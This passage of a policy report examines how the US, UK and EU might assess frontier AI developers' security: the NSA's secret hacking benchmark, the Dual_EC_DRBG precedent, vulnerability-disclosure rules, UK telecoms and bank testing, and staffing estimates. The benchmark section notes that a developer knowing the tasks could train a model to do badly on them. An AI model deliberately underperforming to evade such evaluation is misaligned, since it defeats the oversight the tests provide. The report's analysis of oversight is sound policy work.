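By December, the administration was also encouraging companies to arrange some oversight themselves. Six companies agreed, in a voluntary accord signed in September, to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors could see parts of a company that the NSA's benchmark doesn't cover. But the company chooses and pays them, and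 the announced milestones concern how models behave rather than how well the company protects its model weights.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors could investigate a theft of model weights, but normally only after the crime had begun.

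### The NSA's conflicting roles

A body that both writes a test and applies it can miss its own mistakes. Suppose the NSA builds its benchmark around breaking into Windows networks, and a new model is mediocre at that but excellent at attacking cloud services. The model would score below the threshold, and nobody outside the government would know the benchmark had a gap. A benchmark could also wrongly flag a harmless model, which would delay the model and waste the evaluators' time.

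The main argument for giving the NSA this job is its expertise. Its specialists can tell whether a model has found a technique that any competent criminal uses or one that only a few governments have mastered. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in this respect. The NSA also has secure laboratories and cleared staff, and it shares the work of writing the benchmark with CISA and the Treasury.

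IAPS, whose earlier memo had proposed several of the order's measures, welcomed the order for strengthening the partnership between government and industry but thought important questions about implementation remained. The order does at least make specific officials responsible for work that hadn't clearly been anyone's job.

The NSA's other interests are harder to reconcile with judging. It wants to use the best models, and officials have told reporters that it has already used one to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. A low threshold would give it early access to more models. A harsh assessment could damage its relationship with a company whose product it wants to buy. A company in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, on the other hand, might expect harsher treatment than its rivals. There is no public evidence of bias in either direction, but the process is secret, so bias is difficult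 to rule out.

Semafor's columnist, who defends the secrecy, argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start in learning what new models can do, which could help with both attack and defence. He thinks officials would naturally want to keep that private. If he is right, testing and use are closely connected, because the 30 days also give the NSA time to explore a model as a weapon. The limits on use that the order calls for could allow such work, and outsiders can't read them.

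#### Checking a secret test

Hickok points out that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give GAO, the federal auditor, any role. A company that thinks the NSA treated it more strictly than a competitor would have little to compare its treatment with.

The benchmark needs some protection from developers as well as foreign spies, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them. De Mooy accepts that governments can reasonably review dangerous models before release, and proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the American government published the key length above which encryption needed a licence but kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publicly describe the hacking abilities that trigger a review and keep the individual tasks classified.

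This would be harder than publishing a key length, because hacking ability has no single agreed unit. A threshold such as "can take over a well-defended company network without human help" would still be open to dispute, as the debate about AISI's Zero Energy range shows. But it would let Congress ask whether a model that met the public description had gone through the secret test.

Central testing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. The danger would be greatest if developers handed over weights, because attackers could then steal them from the government. Testing through the developer's servers would avoid extra copies of the weights, but it could let the developer observe the test.

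### The precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA has influenced a public security standard before, and the results still affect how much people trust the agency. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard containing four methods of generating random numbers. One of these methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was much slower than the others and relied on two constants of unexplained origin.

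The constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply such a point by a number, but practically impossible to look at the result and recover the number. The generator stores a secret number, *s*, and does two things in each round:

- It outputs most of the x-coordinate of *s*Q.
- It replaces *s* with the x-coordinate of *s*P.

Suppose the person who chose the constants also kept a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. From one output, this person can recover the point *s*Q by trying the roughly 65,000 possible values of the missing part. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, whose x-coordinate is the next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces.

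Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in August 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had kept *d*, and NIST left the method in its standard. In September 2013, the New York Times reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard. NIST then advised against using the method and removed it the following year. Many cryptographers believe the NSA kept *d*, but there is still no public proof.

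An intruder also took advantage of the design. The network company Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with a different value of Q. In 2012, the intruder secretly replaced that value with another, which would have allowed them to read customers' encrypted traffic. Three years later, in December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code.

#### NIST's dependence on the NSA

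NIST published the standard even though its staff already had reason to be suspicious. According to correspondence that later became public, a NIST cryptographer asked in 2004 where Q came from. A contributor to the draft replied that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a verifiable way and had not allowed him to discuss the matter publicly.

In July 2014, NIST's outside advisory committee reviewed what had gone wrong. It concluded that NIST could ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly with outside experts, and review its legal duty to consult the NSA where this limited its independence.

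The NSA's unexplained advice hasn't always been harmful. In the 1970s, it worked with IBM on an encryption standard called DES, and the two kept the reasons for parts of the design secret. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics published a powerful new attack and found that those parts of DES resisted it unusually well. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made it easier for a wealthy attacker to try every possible key. For years, people outside government couldn't tell which of the agency's suggestions helped them.

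Dual_EC_DRBG is an imperfect precedent for the AI benchmark. Companies built the random number method into their products, so a weakness in it exposed their customers directly. A benchmark isn't part of the product, so if the NSA designed it badly, or in its own interest, the main harm would be a wrong judgement about a model.

In one respect, however, the benchmark is more worrying. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because NIST had published the method about a year earlier, but outside researchers cannot examine a classified benchmark. NIST also has less power now, since it could have refused to publish the NSA's method in 2006 but can only give its opinion under the order.

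The precedent applies more closely to developer security. If the NSA recommended a particular device for protecting model weights, developers would have to trust that the NSA didn't know how to break into it. The NSA has a strong reason to give honest advice, since Chinese or Russian spies might find any weakness it kept secret. A careful developer would still want a second opinion or a second layer of defence from another supplier. Advice from CISA, ANSSI or the BSI would raise less suspicion, because none of them breaks into foreign networks as part of its work.

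### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

An agency that both protects and attacks networks has to decide whether to tell the manufacturer each time it discovers an unknown software flaw. If it does, customers can install a fix, but so can the agency's foreign targets. If it keeps the flaw secret, the agency can use the flaw for spying, but other attackers may find it too.

The White House published a charter for these decisions, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017. It works like this:

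1. The agency that finds the flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat informs the other members, including the Commerce Department and Homeland Security, within one working day.
3. Members have five working days to object to the finder's recommendation.
4. If they can't agree, a board made up of the members votes.
5. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the manufacturer should normally hear within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

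Members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could cause, and how valuable it is for intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023, including ten they had previously chosen to keep secret. It didn't reveal how many they were still keeping, so outsiders can't calculate what share they disclose.

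A wrong decision can do serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years, then lost control of a tool that exploited it. It warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017, but many organisations were slow to install it. That left them exposed to criminals or state hackers using the leaked tool, and in May the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across Britain.

In Britain, GCHQ has published a similar process. The default is to disclose a flaw, and the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that handles the most difficult cases. This gives a defender the final say, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, as are the people who would lose the use of a disclosed flaw.

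AI models can find flaws quickly, so these decisions come up more often. In Britain's trials on public sector software, the models found more than 400 flaws. A committee that discusses flaws individually would struggle to keep up with several batches of that size.

The order gives the NSA a role in the clearinghouse that coordinates repairs, but it doesn't require the agency to send the clearinghouse what it finds while testing a developer's model. The 2017 charter also allows agreements with private companies to restrict what the government discloses. A confidentiality agreement meant to protect the developer could therefore delay the repair of a flaw in another company's product, unless it made an exception for such flaws.

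Suppose an unreleased model finds a way into a device that several developers use to protect their weights and that a foreign ministry also uses. Telling the manufacturer would protect the developers, but keeping quiet could give the NSA access to the ministry. The charter lets other agencies argue for disclosure, but only after the NSA has reported the flaw. An independent evaluator who saw the test results would make the flaw much harder to overlook.

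### A proposal for separate assessors

Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), suggests dividing the NSA's job. She would leave the benchmark with the agencies named in the order but give the testing to federally funded research and development centres, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres are non-profit or university-run organisations that do long-term work for the government.

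A developer would volunteer a model, and the defence department would assign it to one of the centres. The centre would test the model in a secure laboratory, keep complete records, and write a classified report stating, for each threshold, whether the model exceeds it, falls below it, or the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would use that report to make the final decision.

Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services used by federal agencies. Independent assessors examine a cloud company's security, and government officials decide whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's requirements are public, so a company can see what the assessors should check. But under Liu's plan the benchmark would stay secret, and a developer would have to trust that it measured the right things.

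Liu's full memo, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. The centres would begin with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, using the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time staff. She acknowledges that these are rough estimates and that the defence department and the centres would have to provide a proper figure.

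The plan would make an NSA director's unexplained decision easier to detect. If a report found that a model had exceeded every threshold and the director declined to designate it, the file would show the disagreement. A congressional committee with the right clearances could ask for the reasons.

The centres would be more independent of developers than of the NSA. Their contracts restrict outside work, so an AI company couldn't reward them with business. But the government pays them, and the defence department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the ones Liu recommends. The NSA itself sponsors one centre she lists, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre might hesitate to tell the NSA, its main customer, that the agency's benchmark was poor. The defence department could reduce this problem by choosing a centre with another sponsor and letting it report weaknesses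 in the benchmark directly to Congress.

Liu considered CAISSI for the role but doubted it had enough staff to finish evaluations within 30 days. She also thought the administration wanted to keep authority with national security bodies. CAISSI does have agreements with developers and experience testing their models, which the research centres would need time to acquire. It could repeat a sample of the centres' tests with its own unclassified methods, and a large difference in the results would be a reason to re-examine them.

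The proposed assessors would still examine models rather than the companies that make them. Liu comes closest to addressing theft in a second recommendation, that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. One possible criterion is that a partner can protect its access to the model. An electricity company might then have to prove it could keep intruders away from a new model, while the developer that holds the weights would face no equivalent test.

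## What have other regulators gained from cyber agencies' help?

Under Liu's plan, one body would test AI models and another would act on the results. British authorities have split similar work for years in telecoms and banking. These arrangements have a published record of the weaknesses assessors found and what companies did about them, which the AI bodies mostly lack.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the expertise | Who decides what to do | What the public can read |
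|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Huawei's own vetted staff, under NCSC direction | Telecoms operators and ministers | Yearly reports with technical detail |
| Telecoms security rules | The NCSC, when the regulator asks | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Regular reports with some passages removed |
| Mock attacks on banks | Private testers, with some NCSC input | The bank, under its regulators' supervision | Yearly summaries that name no bank |

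### The Huawei centre

British phone companies bought much of their network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government feared this could expose the networks to spying or disruption. In November 2010, under arrangements with the government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists would examine its products for weaknesses. An oversight board followed in 2014. The NCSC's chief executive chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

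Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid for it. The NCSC sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level intelligence officers need. Vetting typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. Three recruits failed it in 2017 and another in 2018, and all four had to leave. By the end of 2018, the centre had 38 staff.

The NCSC therefore provided direction and vetting rather than staff. GCHQ led the appointment of the centre's senior managers, and the NCSC approved its yearly programme and reviewed its technical competence.

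Commsrisk, a trade website, questioned how independent a centre could be when Huawei paid for it. To address this concern, the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young for a yearly audit of whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, hiring or access to code. The auditors found only minor problems, but they didn't assess the quality of the technical work or whether the arrangement was a good idea. The NCSC judged the technical work, although it also chaired the board and helped direct the centre.

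#### Why the board offered only limited assurance

The board concluded in its 2016 and 2017 reports that the centre had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were sufficiently controlled. In 2018, the board offered only "limited assurance", for two reasons.

One was that the centre couldn't confirm it was examining the right software. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns this into the program that a machine runs. If the centre could rebuild a product from its source code and get an equivalent program, it would know that the code it had inspected matched the software on equipment in British networks. Huawei's build process was too disorganised for this. By 2018 the company had managed a repeatable build for one product, but no British operator could install that version.

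The other was that Huawei's products used software from outside suppliers whose existing support would end in 2020, often years before Huawei planned to retire the products. Operators could then be left with equipment that nobody would fix when new flaws were found.

A year later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) reported no material progress on either problem. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. In one version of Huawei's software for mobile base stations, it found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating to 2006. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a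 safe one.

The NCSC also checked Huawei's account of its own procedures. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described how it managed software from outside suppliers. NCSC staff then picked OpenSSL as an example and had specific searches run on Huawei's live development database. The searches showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of versions, including some with known flaws. An assessor could test an AI developer similarly, by asking how it restricts access to its model weights and then asking to see, on the spot, every account that can read them.

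The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors (deliberate hidden ways in). The evidence didn't establish this, because the centre couldn't yet be sure that the code it had read was the code in use.

#### What the centre achieved

Operators learned about weaknesses they could partly guard against, for example by restricting who could connect to the equipment. The NCSC also understood Huawei's products well enough that, in an emergency, it could have told the company how to repair those already in Britain.

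Getting Huawei to change how it wrote software was much harder. In 2010, the NCSC's predecessor demanded proper control over software versions. The centre reported many of the same problems in 2016, and Huawei rejected its findings. Huawei later promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the board called this an initial budget for activities Huawei hadn't yet specified. The board's next report again found only limited progress, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*.

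In July 2020, the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks. The immediate cause was American sanctions that cut off Huawei's supply of chips, so the ban is weak evidence of the centre's influence.

#### How far an AI developer resembles Huawei

An AI developer could host a similar centre. The assessors would see the company's secrets because they would be its employees, and their security clearances would let the NCSC discuss some of its own secrets with them. Government security teams approved the building in Banbury, and Huawei's headquarters accepted it as a safe place for all the company's source code.

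But the centre studied the products Huawei sold, not whether a spy could steal secrets from Huawei's own offices, which is the question that matters for model weights. The NCSC also aimed to have each relevant product evaluated at least every two years. In that time, a frontier developer could replace its leading model several times and rebuild much of the infrastructure around it.

Huawei also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since British operators might stop buying from it if the NCSC lost confidence in its products. An American AI developer has less to lose in Britain. Its customers there may not care much about theft of its model weights, because the service they pay for would keep working.

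### The NCSC's advice to Ofcom

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires phone and internet companies to find and reduce risks to their networks, and Ofcom enforces it. The *Joint statement from Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre*, made while the bill was going through Parliament, explains each body's role. The NCSC gives technical advice and has "no formal role in Ofcom's regulatory procedures". Ofcom decides whether a company has broken the law and whether to fine it.

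They have since agreed a memorandum on their roles and sharing information, according to the UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice*. There seems to be no published equivalent for the NCSC and AISI.

Much of the NCSC's contribution came before Ofcom began enforcing the Act. The UK government based the technical content of its code of practice on draft guidance by NCSC experts. The code sets out 258 measures that larger providers should take. These aren't binding, but Ofcom and the courts must take them into account. If a company hasn't adopted a measure, Ofcom can therefore ask why without having to reveal any intelligence that led the NCSC to recommend it.

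#### What the two bodies may tell each other

The NCSC can give Ofcom intelligence about threats to the companies it regulates. But the NCSC won't share a company's commercially confidential or sensitive information, or details of an attack it helped the company respond to, unless the company consents. In its agreement with the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, the NCSC has also promised to protect information that organisations give it in confidence, according to Edgar in *NCSC and ICO Sign Agreement to Partner on Cyber Threat Intelligence*.

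These promises make it easier for a company to ask for help, because the call won't lead straight to a fine. But the NCSC could then know about a serious weakness that the regulator doesn't. The Act reduces this problem by requiring companies to report significant security incidents to Ofcom themselves. An AI regulator that copied the consent rule without a similar reporting duty could learn very little.

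Ofcom also hired its own specialists. Some members of Parliament had doubted that it could find enough, but it finished recruiting in early 2024, according to its *Security report for the period October 2022-October 2024* (2024). The two bodies expected Ofcom to need less advice as its expertise grew. In-house experts also make it easier to question the agency's advice. NIST's advisers had said that being able to do so was essential after the NSA's random number method failed.

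#### Inspections and fines

By September 2025, Ofcom was supervising 38 companies and had assessed their progress on 67 of the code's measures. Some companies trusted suppliers too readily, and some tested equipment only after agreeing to buy it. About half of the seven largest companies were likely to miss deadlines for controlling who can get into their systems. Ofcom (2026) didn't consider any of this serious enough for a formal investigation.

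Ofcom's only known fine under the Act's security rules by then was £17.5 million for BT, over failures in the service that handles emergency calls. The cause was a technical fault rather than an attack, but the Act's definition of a "security compromise" includes outages. Ofcom later fined Vonage £700,000 and Gigaclear £122,500 under other rules, again over emergency calls. In December 2025, it opened another case against BT after a software problem stopped calls between EE (BT's mobile network) and other networks, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following voice service interconnect outages* (2025). That case was still open in August 2026.

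None of these cases shows whether Ofcom could fine a company for weak defences against foreign spies. Outages are much easier to prove, because customers notice them. Companies reported 616 outages and similar faults in the year to September 2025 but only nine cyber incidents, and Ofcom was checking whether the cyber figure was accurate. By October 2024, Ofcom hadn't used its power to enter a company's premises, though it later said it would use inspections and targeted tests more.

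Ofcom has nevertheless acted against a threat the NCSC knew about. Phone networks use addresses called Global Titles to exchange control messages, such as requests to locate a phone. Some British companies leased their addresses to outsiders. People had used British addresses to track phones and intercept text messages containing login codes. After a public consultation and more work with the NCSC, Ofcom banned the leasing in April 2025. It didn't have to disclose who had been spying on whom, because the rule applied to every operator that held British mobile numbers.

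A regulator could do the same for AI. If the NCSC knew that a foreign state could defeat a certain type of device, the regulator could require all frontier developers to add a second layer of defence behind it. Britain would first need a law that places security duties on AI developers, as the 2021 Act does for telecoms companies.

### Mock attacks on banks

The Bank of England's CBEST scheme comes closest to a developer security assessment. Testers imitate real attackers and try to break into a financial company's live systems. The scheme reached its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). A test has four main stages:

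1. The company and its regulators agree which important services to test. Only a small group inside the company knows about the test.
2. A private threat intelligence firm works out who might attack the company and how, and writes realistic scenarios.
3. Accredited private testers carry out the attacks, and the company's security staff respond as they would to real intruders.
4. The company reviews the results with its regulators and plans repairs.

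For example, testers might find an employee's name and job online, send a convincing message to get a password, and use it to try to reach the bank's payment system. They learn whether they can get there and whether anyone notices them.

TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank and national central banks published in 2018, is similar. It has preparation, testing and closing stages, and private specialists again supply the threat intelligence and carry out the attack. Afterwards, the attackers and the company's defenders review the attack together. The scheme gives countries a common method, so a bank that operates in several of them doesn't need a separate test for each regulator. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial institutions that the authorities select to undergo tests of this kind, normally at least every three years.

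Cyber agencies play a fairly small part in both CBEST and TIBER-EU. The NCSC contributed advice to the latest CBEST report, with examples of how known hacking groups operate, but private firms did the testing. Under TIBER-EU, a national cyber or intelligence agency may comment on the general picture of threats to the financial sector, depending on the country.

#### What the tests keep finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments. The testers' scenarios covered state hackers, criminals, disloyal insiders and attacks through suppliers, and the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Most of the weaknesses were ordinary ones:

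- computers without the latest security updates
- weak passwords, or passwords stored in spreadsheets and shared folders
- staff and service accounts with more access than they needed
- too little separation between parts of the network
- monitoring that missed early signs of an attack
- helpdesks that didn't check who was calling

The regulators had also stressed basic precautions in the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), where they wrote that they were doing so "again". The repetition could mean that companies fail to act on the findings. It could also arise because the regulators don't test the same companies every year, and because a large company's network changes constantly, so new mistakes can replace old ones. The published summaries don't follow individual companies, so they can't show which explanation is right.

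The companies also rated their own ability to use threat intelligence, and their average scores beat their targets in every area. But testers were getting into their systems with badly stored passwords, so a regulator should be cautious about relying on a company's own view of its security.

#### A similar test for AI developers

Much of the method would carry over to frontier AI developers. They also have suppliers, helpdesks and administrators with too much access, and a thief would probably try all of these before using a secret technique. Testers would need help from AI specialists to find every copy of the model weights. They could then send a harmless file as large as the weights out of the company's network to test whether the company noticed.

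The Bank encourages companies to change testers between assessments, so that no single tester's habits shape the results. This would be harder for AI companies, because few testing firms know both how states attack networks and how developers train models.

As with any private test, a pass would be weak evidence that the developer could stop a method known only to intelligence agencies. An NCSC or NSA expert could suggest which defences the testers should assume an intruder has already beaten. The testers could then start the test from behind those defences without learning how anyone had got through them.

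### How secret knowledge led to public action

The Huawei board published its full technical analysis in 2018 and 2019 and saw no need for a secret annex. It could publish it all because its evidence came from Huawei's code and engineering records. The NCSC's knowledge of attackers may have influenced which products the centre examined first, but readers didn't need that knowledge to understand why an unrepaired flaw from 2006 was a problem.

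Ofcom relied instead on general rules that companies could read in advance. The financial regulators combined results from many companies so that readers couldn't tell which bank had which weakness. That would be difficult with frontier AI developers because there are so few. A yearly report on five companies might let a well-informed reader guess which one had failed, so a government would probably have to wait to publish until the companies had fixed their weaknesses.

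In each case, too, someone other than the NCSC made the final decision and could explain it without citing intelligence. The Huawei centre's results went to operators, which decided how to protect their own networks.

#### The powers behind these arrangements

Much of Ofcom's work depends on legal powers that AISI and its American counterpart don't have. Companies must answer Ofcom's questions about their security, and when one gave poor answers, Ofcom sent it a written warning. According to Ofcom's *Our network security and network resilience work*, the regulator also runs a testing scheme called TBEST with telecoms companies, the government and the NCSC, and can legally require a company to undergo a test. An AI institute would have to persuade the developer to take part.

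The AI Office is in a stronger position, since it can demand information and impose fines. But it is unclear whether it can order a mock attack on a developer's corporate network, as European financial authorities can for the banks they select.

Huawei let vetted assessors at the centre examine its source code for years by agreement, without a law like the 2021 Act. But agreement was less useful for getting Huawei to fix the problems they found. In autumn 2018, the board asked Huawei for a plan to fix just one product, then gave it more time when the first version was inadequate. By March 2019, the NCSC still hadn't seen a credible plan.

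## How much of the gap can lent experts fill?

Ofcom took the NCSC's advice but also hired its own specialists, and an AI body that checked developers' security would probably have to do the same. Reviewing five frontier developers a year might take only ten or eleven full-time posts, about four of them for people with experience of real break-ins. Cyber agencies with hundreds or thousands of staff could probably lend four, though they badly need such people themselves. Much of the remaining work requires permanent staff or access to the company, which a loan can't supply.

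### What the borrowing bodies have

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Funded through the European Commission | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Less than a third of AISI's |
| AISI | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | More than three times CAISSI's |

The two figures for CAISSI differ because they count different funding. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives only the centre's yearly allocation of $10 million. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan that CAISSI receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund.

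The same accounts roughly agree about AISI's budget and differ mainly about CAISSI's. The Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISSI's $10 million, or about $80 million, while Transformer puts it at almost six times $15 million, or almost $90 million. The amounts for AISI in the table come from this arithmetic.

CAISSI would be unwise to create permanent jobs with a two-year loan. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million, the ceiling the House Appropriations Committee had set. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, but Congress has passed neither bill.

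CAISI is constrained by expertise as well as money. Transformer reports that it is widely credited with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. That experience is valuable for testing models, but nobody learns from it how a foreign intelligence service gets into a company.

The AI Office may have more of the right skills. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Pisonero Hernández. It is unclear from this how many are cyber specialists and whether any of them has investigated an attack by a state. Assigning ten people solely to developers' defences would also occupy about a quarter of the unit's staff.

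### What the American agencies can spare

CISA's workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. That was below the 2,649 posts to which the administration had proposed cutting the agency in its 2026 budget. CISA lost more staff during a shutdown of its parent department in 2026.

The losses included people who would be useful in assessing a developer's security. Bhakta (2026) reports in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that CISA dismissed red team members. Nearly all of its senior officials had also left by mid-2025, according to an internal memo described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

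The government has since changed course. On 25 November 2026, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to hire over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. But according to a figure given at a congressional hearing six days earlier, CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025. If that figure was current, the agency was no larger than it had been the previous December, presumably because others had left. Hiring 400 more would still leave it several hundred people below its January 2025 size.

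New recruits also can't start classified work immediately. In September 2026, about 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. Lending staff to CAISI would compete with both.

The NSA is much larger and has lost a smaller share of its staff. It shed around 2,000 people in 2025, according to unnamed sources in Defense One's *NSA has 2,000 fewer people now, meeting Trump-admin goal* (2025). The agency's size is secret, but a fact sheet from the state of Maryland put it at 39,000, so the cut would be about 5 per cent. Which staff left matters more for CAISI than how many, and Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025) reported that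 it was unclear how many of the NSA's hacking and codebreaking specialists remained.

The NSA now wants some of these people back. The Record's *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit* reports that the agency has revived Tailored Access Operations, its elite unit for breaking into foreign networks, and organised a reunion partly to persuade former members to return. A former official said the unit was also due a significant budget increase in October 2026, according to a Washington Post report carried by Infobae as *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). CAISSI would therefore be asking for experts whom the NSA is already struggling to recruit for its own operations.

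A reorganisation makes the NSA's plans harder to predict. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that the agency is forming five centres, including one for cybersecurity and one for AI, which should be fully working by January 2027. It wasn't clear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where Nakasone had placed the NSA security centre. The new AI centre could give CAISSI an obvious place to ask for help, or absorb the specialists CAISSI wants.

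Another possible source is the US Tech Force, a government programme that recruits technical staff. By late May 2026, about six months after its launch, it had hired ten people, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The June order told the government's personnel office to expand cyber hiring through the programme, and by late November it had hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies, MeriTalk reports. The government can evidently recruit engineers quickly when it makes hiring them a priority. It isn't clear how many of these engineers have investigated hacking by foreign states, or whether any work for CAISSI.

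### Demands on the European agencies

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, and 337 of these required its support, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Those 337 amount to more than six a week. The year before, 429 incidents required support, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*. The number it considered nationally significant fell much further, from 204 to 80.

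These totals don't show that its specialists have more free time, because one serious attack can occupy a team for months. States also account for much of its urgent work. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said it had managed over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75 per cent were linked to states (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*).

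ANSSI had 658 staff in 2025 and recorded 1,366 incidents in which an attacker had succeeded, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*. Four people would be 0.6 per cent of its workforce, but probably a much larger share of those who track foreign intelligence services. The agency has other skills that an AI body could use. That year, it carried out 51 on-site audits to check whether equipment gave off signals that a spy could pick up and read. Few AI engineers would know how to check a data centre for this.

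Germany's BSI and the EU's ENISA have taken on new duties as well. The BSI has supervised companies under Germany's new cybersecurity law since December 2025, while ENISA has had to test American models, prepare a testing platform and help write guidance. Either agency could send someone to the AI Office, but it would have to postpone some of this work or hire a replacement.

### How many people would reviews take?

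The following calculation is illustrative. No government has published a staffing plan for developer security assessments, so the team size and review length are assumptions.

Suppose an AI body reviews five developers once a year, and each review takes eight people ten weeks. The reviews take 5 × 8 × 10 = 400 person-weeks a year. If a full-time employee works 44 weeks a year, the body needs 400 ÷ 44 ≈ 9.1 full-time staff.

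If they are all on two-year secondments and spend the first three months learning, each contributes 21 useful months out of 24. The body then needs 9.1 ÷ (21/24) = 10.4 posts. If three of the eight people on each review must be intrusion specialists, who know from experience how attackers get into networks, they fill three-eighths of the posts, or 3.9.

The length of the posting makes a large difference, because every new arrival has to spend three months learning:

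| Length of each posting | Posts needed | Posts for intrusion specialists | Intrusion specialists needed over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 18.2 | 6.8 | 55 |
| One year | 12.1 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Two years | 10.4 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Four years | 9.7 | 3.6 | 4 |

Short postings put CAISSI at a disadvantage. The American rotation programme for cyber staff normally limits postings to a year, so CAISSI might need 18 or more specialists to keep about four and a half posts filled over four years. British loans can last two years and EU secondments four, so AISI and the AI Office could do the same work with far fewer people.

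The totals are also based on reviews running one after another for 50 weeks of the year, with staff covering for colleagues on leave. If two reviews overlapped, the body would need 16 people during the overlap, including six intrusion specialists. It would need still more people for urgent work, such as examining a developer after a break-in.

CAISSI would struggle to pay for 10.4 posts. Mingyan Liu's estimate for her proposed testing centres works out at very roughly $0.5 million to $0.9 million a year per full-time person. At that rate, the posts would cost roughly $5 million to $9 million a year, at least half of CAISSI's yearly allocation. The real cost could be lower, because reviewing a company's defences takes less computing than testing its models. The AI Office would save the most by borrowing national experts, because their home employers keep paying their salaries.

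### Which parts of an assessment can a loan cover?

Intrusion specialists can contribute to most of an assessment, but some steps depend more on continuity or authority than on knowledge of attackers.

| Step | What it mainly needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
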